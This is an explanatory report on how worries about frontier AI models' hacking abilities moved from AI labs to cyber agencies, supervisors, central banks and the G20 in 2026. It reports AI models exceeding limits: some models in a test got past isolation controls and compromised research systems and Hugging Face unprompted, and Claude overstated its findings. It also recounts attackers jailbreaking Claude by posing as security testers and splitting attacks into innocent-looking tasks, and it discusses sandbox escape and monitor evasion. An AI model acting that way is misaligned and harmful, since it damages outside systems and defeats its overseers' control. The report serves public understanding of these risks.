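# How concerns about AI security spread from AI labs to cybersecurity, financial regulators and central banks

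## Which communities were involved, and what does each one do?

In 2026 central banks and financial regulators began to treat the hacking ability of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as a threat to the financial system. The companies that build these models had raised the concern first. Their newest models could find flaws in widely used software and write the code to attack them, and the companies feared what would happen if criminals or hostile states used them to do the same. Anthropic, one of these companies, made its warning public in April. Less than five months later, the concern had reached the finance ministers of the G20, the group of the world's major economies.

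Two letters by Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, show how fast the official view moved. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that watches for dangers to the financial system, and in that role he writes to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before they meet. His letter of 13 April 2026 was mostly about the conflict in the Middle East and its effect on markets. He wanted governments to monitor sovereign bond markets, asset valuations and private credit, meaning loans that investment funds rather than banks make to companies (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He mentioned AI only once, when he counted AI-related businesses among the sectors whose valuations already looked stretched. He did not mention cyber attacks, although six days earlier Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too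 good at hacking for public release.

On 28 August Bailey wrote again, calling the possible effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" for the financial system, as quoted in Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* took him to be ranking it above every other danger to global finance. But in its press release the Financial Stability Board (2026) put the phrase in a passage about AI, after a separate passage on markets, so he may have been ranking the risks of AI alone. The letter still included all three of April's worries. Even on the narrower reading the change was large, and Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* described the focus on AI as a departure from his previous two letters. The FSB's October summary,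 which appears in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), still put AI alongside sovereign bonds and private credit as a risk to the global system.

### One flaw, many banks

The people who carried the concern from the labs to the G20 use different vocabularies, but one invented example covers most of the terms. Suppose several hundred banks use the same program to exchange files with customers, and a mistake in its code lets an outsider in without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can attack. Specialists call it a zero-day while the program's maker doesn't know about it. An exploit is a working way to use the mistake, often a short piece of code. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks. Human experts used to need days or weeks to write an exploit, according to *Warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), by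 the European Systemic Risk Board.

A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the maker privately and gives it time, usually 90 days, to write a fix (a patch) before publishing the details. Each bank then has to test the patch before installing it, because a bad patch can itself take a system down. The patch window is the time from the flaw's discovery until a bank has fixed it in its own systems. Banks can manage this process while serious flaws are rare. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, feared that frontier models would find so many flaws at once that banks would have to choose between leaving some unpatched and installing patches they had not properly tested.

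If an attacker gets in first, the outcome depends on the bank's operational resilience, which is its ability to keep critical services such as payments running through a disruption or to restore them afterwards. Asking whether this particular bank could cope is microprudential work, which concerns the safety of individual firms. Macroprudential work concerns the safety of the financial system as a whole, so it looks at the common exposure of the several hundred banks that run the same program, since one failure can hit them all together. A bank that pays to search the program for flaws also benefits all the others, and Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mythos moment?* that firms may underinvest in the search for this reason.

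Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the economy. If many banks could not make payments for a week and frightened customers began moving their money elsewhere, the disruption might become systemic. A one-day outage at one bank would fall far short of that. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) distinguishes systemic risk from "systematic" risk, in which attackers strike many institutions independently. Systematic risk becomes systemic when the attacks together do enough harm to impair the financial system itself.

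### AI labs and government testers

The labs that matter most here are Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies. Their safety and security teams test new models for misuse, which is harm that people do with an AI system, and loss of control, which is harm from a system that acts against its operators' wishes. The labs' main power is deciding who can use a model. They can release it to everyone, hold it back, or give it only to selected or verified users, usually defenders, which is called controlled access. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a restricted group of partners and later added organisations in more than 15 countries, while OpenAI opened its models more widely but checked the identity of security users who wanted fewer restrictions. Governments can overrule such choices. In June 2026 the US government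 issued an export control directive, and Anthropic cut foreign users off from its two newest models until the government lifted the control on 1 July.

The labs rely on their own experiments and on records of what their customers do. In one study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and matched 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Outsiders cannot easily repeat such work because only the company has the logs. Anthropic also has products to sell, and APRA, Australia's bank supervisor, recalled people asking whether the company's April announcement was a hoax or "just great PR".

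The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, provided the main independent check. It has no statutory power to block a release, and it depends on the labs to let it test models early. AISI relies on controlled experiments. Some are short puzzles in which a model must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden token. Others take place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where attacks can be run safely. In one range, stealing data from a corporate network takes 32 steps, which Crisanto and colleagues estimate would take a human expert about 14 to 20 hours. The early ranges had no active defenders, so success in them was weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded bank.

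Financial authorities have relied heavily on these tests. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, used AISI's scores as their main measure of what the models can do. The ESRB called them "official benchmarks" and reprinted one of AISI's charts, though it conceded that data on real-world use were limited. When several financial bodies agree about the models' abilities, it is often because they rely on the same few experiments and on figures from the labs. The European Commission plans to set up its own evaluation capacity in 2027.

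### Security researchers and cyber agencies

Security researchers work for software companies, consultancies and universities, or for themselves. They have no official powers, but they decide when to publish what they find, so they can put some pressure on a software maker that is slow to fix a flaw. Many companies pay them rewards for reporting flaws, and zero-days also sell on a black market. Researchers are convinced by a flaw that somebody else can reproduce, preferably with a working exploit. Confirmed flaws go into a public catalogue with an identifier and, usually, a severity score out of ten.

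National cyber agencies include Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the EU's ENISA. They warn of threats, publish guidance and help organisations deal with attacks. Their role with private banks is mostly advisory. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch a flaw, but not commercial banks. The NCSC is not a regulator and influences finance through working relationships. In July, after a newspaper article called the Bank of England's defences unsophisticated, Bailey (2026) replied in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank works "extremely closely" with the NCSC.

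These agencies give great weight to what attackers do, which they learn from victims and, in the NCSC's case, from its parent intelligence agency, GCHQ. This evidence can arrive long after a laboratory test, or support a different conclusion. The Record reported at the end of August that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. A lab or tester can be right to regard a capability as dangerous from the day a model shows it, even if someone who counts incidents correctly reports nothing unusual for months.

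### Supervisors, central banks and finance ministries

Bank supervisors have the most direct powers over the firms at risk. They license and inspect banks, demand documents, and can penalise a bank or order it to correct its failings. The European Central Bank (ECB) does this for the largest banks in the euro area, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) for Canada's, and APRA for Australia's. Much of their influence comes through supervisory expectations, in which a supervisor tells firms what it will look for under existing rules. For example, Wealth Professional reported that OSFI tied its bulletin on frontier AI to three guidelines already in force, on technology and cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers. OSFI published the bulletin in April, the same month as Anthropic's announcement, so the concern did not spread strictly from one community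 to the next.

Supervisors trust the information they can get from the banks themselves: software inventories, incident reports, recovery plans, and the results of controlled attacks by hired testers. The ECB asked the banks it supervises for a comprehensive action plan by 31 October 2026. It could not have made a similar demand of Anthropic, or ordered a software maker to fix a faulty program faster. EU law covers these groups in separate statutes. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms and some of their technology suppliers. The AI Act covers developers of AI models, including foreign ones that place a model on the EU market. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software makers, but it applies in full only from December 2027.

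Central banks issue money, keep payment systems working and lend to banks in an emergency, so they have to deal with a failure that spreads even where another authority supervises the banks. Several, including the Bank of England and the ECB, also supervise banks themselves. Central bank economists are used to working with market prices and long statistical series, and Aldasoro and colleagues studied AI in the same way. They counted the critical software flaws that researchers and companies had reported and found about ten a day in 2022–25, compared with almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They warned that the count depends on the size of the software industry and the security profession, so on its own it is weak evidence about AI. Share prices were even harder to interpret, because cyber security companies lost value when Anthropic announced Mythos, although one might expect a more dangerous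 world to raise demand for their products.

Finance ministries propose financial legislation, control public money and represent their countries at the G7 and the G20. They seldom do their own testing and rely on central banks, supervisors and security agencies for technical evidence. Finance ministers sit in cabinet with the ministers responsible for technology, trade and national security, so they can influence government decisions that no bank supervisor controls, such as restricting the export of a model.

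### The international bodies

Bailey told the G20 in an August letter that "AI will not respect national borders" (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). International bodies exist to deal with such cross-border problems, but most of them can only advise.

The FSB, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions with the main international financial institutions and standard setters. It coordinates their work and promotes common policies, relying heavily on its members' knowledge. It is an advisory body, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Its completed guidance on the adoption of AI in finance lists 12 "sound practices" for firms to consider, as Hodge (2026) reported in *Financial Stability Board sets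 out 12 'sound practices'*. Banks do not have to follow these practices unless their own supervisors require it.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank and research centre for central banks, and it hosts the FSB's secretariat. Its economists use published data and test results, and their papers carry a notice that the views are not necessarily those of the BIS. It also hosts the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards bind a country's banks only after that country has put them into its own rules. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examines its member countries' economies and financial sectors, using their data and its own research. It can attach conditions to its loans, but it can only advise countries that are not borrowing. The G7, a forum of seven rich democracies, makes political commitments that are not legally binding. In May, its finance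 ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and to map the cyber risks of AI models.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has a firmer legal footing, since an EU regulation empowers it to issue formal warnings, as it did on 25 June 2026. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the press release that accompanied the warning's publication on 7 July, reports that the ESRB's board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. A warning is not an order, so the ESRB asked the relevant authorities to take the danger into account "within their respective mandates" and left the choice of measures to them.

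Such advice can still spread quickly, because the people who write it often hold binding powers in another post. The ECB published its letter to banks on the same day as the ESRB's warning, and later that month the EU's three authorities for banking, securities and insurance issued a joint statement that built on both texts, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The ECB has seats on the ESRB's board. Sweden's central bank and its financial supervisor do too, according to Sveriges Riksbank's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (2026). As chair of the FSB, Bailey can only write letters to ministers, but he also runs the Bank of England, which can give orders to British banks.

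## How did AI labs come to treat hacking ability as a danger of their own models?

AI researchers were writing about automated hacking years before any model was good at it. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit the technology. They argued that attackers normally have to choose between scale and quality. A gang can send a million crude emails or study one victim closely, because close study takes skilled people a lot of time. Software that did the skilled work would let attackers do both. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were among the co-authors, worked at OpenAI at the time and later helped found Anthropic.

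A year later OpenAI held back one of its own models, GPT-2, which could write passable English prose. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version because it expected people to use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in stages, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Hacking was barely a concern, since GPT-2 could not write useful code. But OpenAI had now tried releasing a model slowly while watching for harm, and critics had already accused it of calling a product dangerous as a way to advertise it.

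### Written thresholds

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under its policy, each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and sets out the safeguards it would want once a model has them. The policies were initially voluntary, and each company largely designs its own tests and judges the results.

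OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most explicit thresholds for hacking, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits the number of attacks, either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day "exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

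At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before its staff use it on a large scale. At the Critical level, it promised to halt further development until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. The framework is meant for "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. OpenAI also worried that a model that could hack well and act on its own for long periods might break out of the company's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and evade its monitoring, making any other danger from the model harder to contain.

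In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the "critical capability level" for hacking when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI can test for its thresholds fairly directly, by giving a model a hardened target and watching what it does. DeepMind also has to estimate who would use the model, what they could have done without it and how much damage would follow. It uses early-warning tests to flag a model before the model reaches the threshold.

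Anthropic has no threshold for hacking ability. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a table of dangerous abilities, which covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The October 2024 version had listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, but set no threshold. Anthropic explains that it reserves the policy for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and handles others elsewhere, for example through its rules for users. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified on 2 April 2026, five days before it announced Mythos, that it could still pause development whether or not the policy required it. The company's leaders seem to have withheld Mythos on their own judgement, since no written cyber threshold obliged them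 to.

OpenAI's models approached the High level quickly. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of test AISI also uses, in which a model looks for planted weaknesses. By November a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as if every new model might be High. It first gave that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the rating a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack. So in practice OpenAI applied the safeguards once it could no longer be confident that a model was below High, which is an easier condition to meet than the framework's.

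### What the labs saw their customers doing

Besides testing what a model might do for an attacker, the labs can see what attackers use it for, at least when they use the labs' own services. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models for tasks such as translation, background research and fixing code, and OpenAI judged that they had gained little they could not get from other tools.

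*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a far more serious case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The victims it mentioned included technology companies and government agencies but no bank, so the case is evidence that the group was interested in financial firms, but not that it broke into one.

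Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The operators got round this by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes, mostly reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Humans also picked the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision on what data to take.

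Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests, which sometimes reached several operations per second, and outsiders could not check it. The figure measures effort, so it probably understates how much the operation depended on the decisions humans made. Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It was more worried that the group had relied on ordinary open-source hacking tools, because less skilled groups could put together the same set.

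Anthropic's study of the 832 banned accounts, published in June 2026, is a better guide to the ordinary offender than one striking case. According to *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026), most of these users, 560 of them, used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 used it for "lateral movement", which means working through a victim's network after the first break-in. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave every account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year from March 2025 to 56% in the second half.

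Better detection by Anthropic may account for some of that rise, as Guru and colleagues concede, but it is hard to know how much. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample cannot show how common misuse is, and Claude graded the users' technical sophistication. There are some signs of a real shift, as users asked more often for help finding valid accounts inside a network they had already entered and less often for help with phishing emails. But these changes were under ten per cent, and the median user used 16 different techniques in both halves of the year. The study supports the modest conclusion that some attackers, who were all using models anyone could buy, were moving from preparation to live operations.

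### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not intend to sell to everyone. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) described the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had trained it as a general-purpose model, and attributed its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Making a model better at programming may therefore also make it better at hacking.

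Over a few weeks, Anthropic reported, Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, and some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. An attacker could crash any machine running it simply by connecting to it.
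- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. Mythos combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic also compared Mythos with its best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real programs. Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 66.6%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. DataNorth also reported that Mythos turned 72.4% of identified vulnerabilities into working exploits, something earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. If that is right, the larger change was in exploitation, which is the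 slow part of an attacker's work. A model that only finds flaws mostly helps the people who fix them.

Anthropic withheld Mythos to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers to build similar models before long, perhaps including some less interested in safety, and withholding Mythos could not prevent that. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. It hoped eventually to let customers use models as strong as Mythos at scale.

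Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to use the head start. It gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own programs and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers often maintain software that large companies depend on. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. In early June it added about 150 organisations to the project.

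JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Anthropic said little else about finance in the announcement. It listed banking systems first among the things that depend on vulnerable software, and roughly estimated the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year. It warned that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe if abilities like those of Mythos spread to people who would not use them safely. Anthropic also planned to make recommendations on security standards for regulated industries. But it did not explain how a wave of hacking would damage an economy, or mention bank runs, payment systems or financial stability.

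### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI had chosen another way of controlling access two months earlier, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that attackers and defenders ask for the same things. For example, either the owner of some code or an attacker might ask a model to find vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI therefore kept its restrictions for the general public, to avoid helping criminals, but loosened them for people who proved who they were, so that they could do legitimate security work.

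On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Users who passed the strictest checks could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused fewer security requests and could analyse a compiled program without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI proposed to rely on "KYC" ("know your customer"), the a term banks use for identity checks against money laundering. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

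Each approach had a weakness. Anthropic's partners maintained software that huge numbers of people use, so a small group could protect many others, but a small bank or a foreign utility had no way to examine its own systems with Mythos. OpenAI could reach such organisations, but it had to trust many more people, and an identity check is much better at establishing who a user is than at predicting what they will do. OpenAI's models were also less capable at the time. In April it wrote that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its more powerful upcoming models.

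That expectation lasted less than four months. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Before then, during a test of hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced, other OpenAI models had got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident was close to the danger that OpenAI had described in its framework the year before. It showed that hacking, which the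 labs had discussed mainly as misuse, was also a problem of loss of control.

OpenAI stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was indeed Critical. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) included a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had planted. In separate trials under expert supervision, it produced a complete attack on a hardened browser that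 ran commands on the victim's computer.

Two days later OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly strengthened protections. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level, and whether it kept that promise depends on how one reads it. The company continued smaller training runs throughout, under tighter controls, but its framework required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself was to judge whether they were adequate. It also announced that it would revise the framework. By November it had published its safeguards in three stages, covering research, internal use and release, and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表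 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Meanwhile, the two companies' access rules had grown more alike. On 6 October Anthropic opened a verification programme that offered security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, and moved the Glasswing members into it.

### Were the warnings also publicity?

Mythos raised the same suspicion that GPT-2 had. A company gets publicity by declaring its product too powerful to sell, and Anthropic had reasons to want publicity. Glasswing participants would pay for Mythos after their free credits ran out, and by early June Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents to sell shares to the public. Its April announcement also argued that hacking ability was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and Anthropic stood to gain from policies based on that argument. Some security experts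 had a more technical objection. They told Axios that many of the flaws AI tools find are not new or are hard to exploit.

A commercial motive does not make a finding false, though, and both companies took precautions that worked against their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from most of its customers, at least for a while. The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws were also real. Human reviewers had missed them for years, and anyone with the right skills could examine them. But three repaired examples cannot establish a claim about thousands. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later prove it had known of the flaw without revealing the details in the meantime. This was responsible, since the flaws were still open to attack, but it meant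 that in April most people had to take Anthropic's word for the number, unless they were among the partners or the government testers with access to the model.

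## What did financial authorities already fear from AI and from cyber attacks before 2026?

By April 2026, financial authorities had spent about ten years studying how hacking could damage a whole economy, a question that Anthropic's announcement left open. They had also studied AI since at least 2017, but mainly as something banks and investors would use. They usually covered AI and hacking in separate reports, or in separate chapters of the same report.

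### How an attack on one bank could spread

In early February 2016, thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank used it to send payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollars. The orders totaled nearly $1 billion and went over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to instruct one another. The New York Fed stopped most of them, but about $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it vanished through casinos. US prosecutors later blamed hackers working for North Korea.

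The thieves' orders came from the right bank with valid credentials, so the Fed's systems treated them as genuine. The thieves did not have to break into SWIFT's central systems or the Fed. Poor security at one institution could therefore harm a well-defended one that trusted it. SWIFT soon began requiring its customers to have minimum security controls.

International guidance on cyber attacks followed in June 2016, although regulators had circulated a draft before the theft. It came from CPMI and IOSCO, two bodies that set standards for payment systems and securities markets. BIS's *CPMI-IOSCO release guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) describes it as the first internationally agreed guidance on cyber security for the financial industry. Market infrastructures are the payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories through which other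 firms settle their business. According to FX Markets' *Financial market infrastructures get cyber guidance*, each had a year to produce a solid plan for getting its critical systems running within two hours of a cyber disruption. That is hard after an attack because the operator also has to find out whether its records are still correct. If it restarts with corrupted records, it may pass the errors on to every bank that uses it.

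The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) set up a group on cyber risk in 2017. In February 2020 it announced the group's conclusion that a cyber incident could grow into a crisis that threatens financial stability (ESRB, 2020). Ros (2020) described the model behind this conclusion, which has four phases: context, shock, amplification and systemic event. Suppose that a country's banks all settle through one payment system, and that one of the largest has a badly protected server (the context). An attacker gets in and scrambles the customers' balances (the shock). The bank stops making payments, banks expecting its money hold on to their own, and customers of other banks begin to worry about their deposits (amplification). The event becomes systemic once the financial system can no longer absorb the damage, though most real incidents have ended at the shock phase.

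Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk* summarised the ESRB's view that a crisis could follow if attackers destroyed, encrypted or altered important data and people lost faith in the financial system as a result. Altered data may be the worst, because a bank can see that a file is missing but may not notice for weeks that some balances are wrong, and by then its backups may contain the same errors.

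Economists at the New York Fed estimated in 2020 that a cyber attack that stopped any one of the five most active US banks from making payments would significantly affect 38% of the rest of the payment network on average. The estimate came from a simulation using real payment data and depended on assumptions about how the other banks would react.

A chapter of the IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* put most direct reported losses from cyber attacks at around $0.5 million and found that no incident had yet been systemic. The IMF was more worried about the rare very large loss. Its *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability* (2024) reports that the size of these extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A large bank could survive even that. The IMF's case for a systemic danger therefore depended more on what might follow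 an attack than on the money stolen: a loss of confidence, the interruption of a service that nobody else could provide, or contagion through shared technology and financial ties. Silicon Republic's headline, *Extreme cyberattacks could cause bank runs, IMF warns* (2024), emphasized the loss of confidence. The IMF found that some smaller US banks did lose deposits after an attack, but the outflows were modest.

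Two incidents in 2023 were more like attacks through shared technology than like runs. A criminal group exploited a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations, including customer data from several banks. Later that year, an attack on a single cloud company caused outages at about 60 American credit unions. In both cases the attackers reached financial firms through technology the firms shared, so the trouble did not have to spread from one firm to the next.

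### Tests and laws

The Bank of England had been testing banks with simulated attacks since 2014 through its CBEST scheme. Hired testers study the groups most likely to attack a particular bank, copy their methods and try to break into its live systems, while only a few of the bank's staff know about the exercise. The ECB published a framework for similar tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Supervisors learn much more from such tests than from questionnaires. But the testers imitate attackers whom somebody has already observed, so the tests are likely to be slow to include attackers' new abilities.

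By 2022, authorities had spent years asking whether a cyber attack could become systemic, and they were now planning for one. PwC's *ESRB recommends establishing a systemic cyber incident coordination framework* describes how the ESRB that year wanted a common framework for authorities to coordinate their response to a systemic incident across borders, and a macroprudential strategy to reduce the danger beforehand.

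The EU put much of the work on individual firms into law with DORA, its resilience act for finance, which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must report major incidents to their supervisors, keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and test their own defences. The more important firms must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. DORA also lets EU authorities oversee suppliers on which many firms depend. The authorities named the first 19 of these suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

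By the end of 2025, financial authorities had a theory of how cyber attacks spread, a way of testing for them and, in the EU, a law. None of these depended on who the attacker was or what tools they used. That made sense because methods change quickly, but it also meant nobody had to ask what would happen if skilled attacks became easy to carry out.

### AI inside banks and markets

The FSB's first report on AI, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), appeared five years before ChatGPT, when AI in finance mostly meant statistical software for tasks such as scoring borrowers and choosing trades. The futures industry association FIA (2017) summarized the report's main concerns, which included unexpected connections between firms, dependence on outside suppliers and models that were hard to interpret or audit. The FSB also noted that firms were training many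 models on data from a calm period, so the models might produce bad recommendations in a severe downturn.

The list had changed little by November 2024, when the FSB (2024) warned that AI could worsen dependence on suppliers, correlations between markets, model risk and cyber risk, which was now listed separately. But the FSB's follow-up report in October 2025, on how authorities could monitor AI, concentrated on firms' reliance on a few suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

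The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), published that April, describes these fears more fully. It sets out the views of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks after the stability of the British financial system as a whole. The FPC first considered how AI could affect banks' and insurers' own decisions. If many lenders build on the same flawed model or data, they will all underestimate the same risk, lend too cheaply and suffer losses at the same time. The FPC compared this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. The danger was plausible, since about half the firms in a 2024 survey said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used.

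In financial markets, the FPC's main concern was herding, when many traders do the same thing at once. Investment funds that use similar models and data may come to hold similar positions, often with borrowed money. If prices then fall, their lenders demand repayment and the funds all have to sell the same assets at the same time, which pushes prices down further and forces more sales. Each fund may act sensibly for itself without taking account of how its sales affect everyone else. The FPC also considered the possibility that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely.

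There were reasons to doubt that AI would have this effect. Better risk management might keep funds from getting into such positions, and the FSB pointed out that more customised investment products could make investors behave less alike. The FPC saw no sign that autonomous trading models were yet in widespread use, so the concern was about their future use.

The risk of depending on a few AI suppliers was closer to the authorities' work on cyber attacks. If banks came to run customer services on a few bought-in models, the failure of one model might leave many banks unable to make urgent payments. The FPC cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which in July 2024 caused computer failures around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services. A deliberate attack on a supplier could do the same damage.

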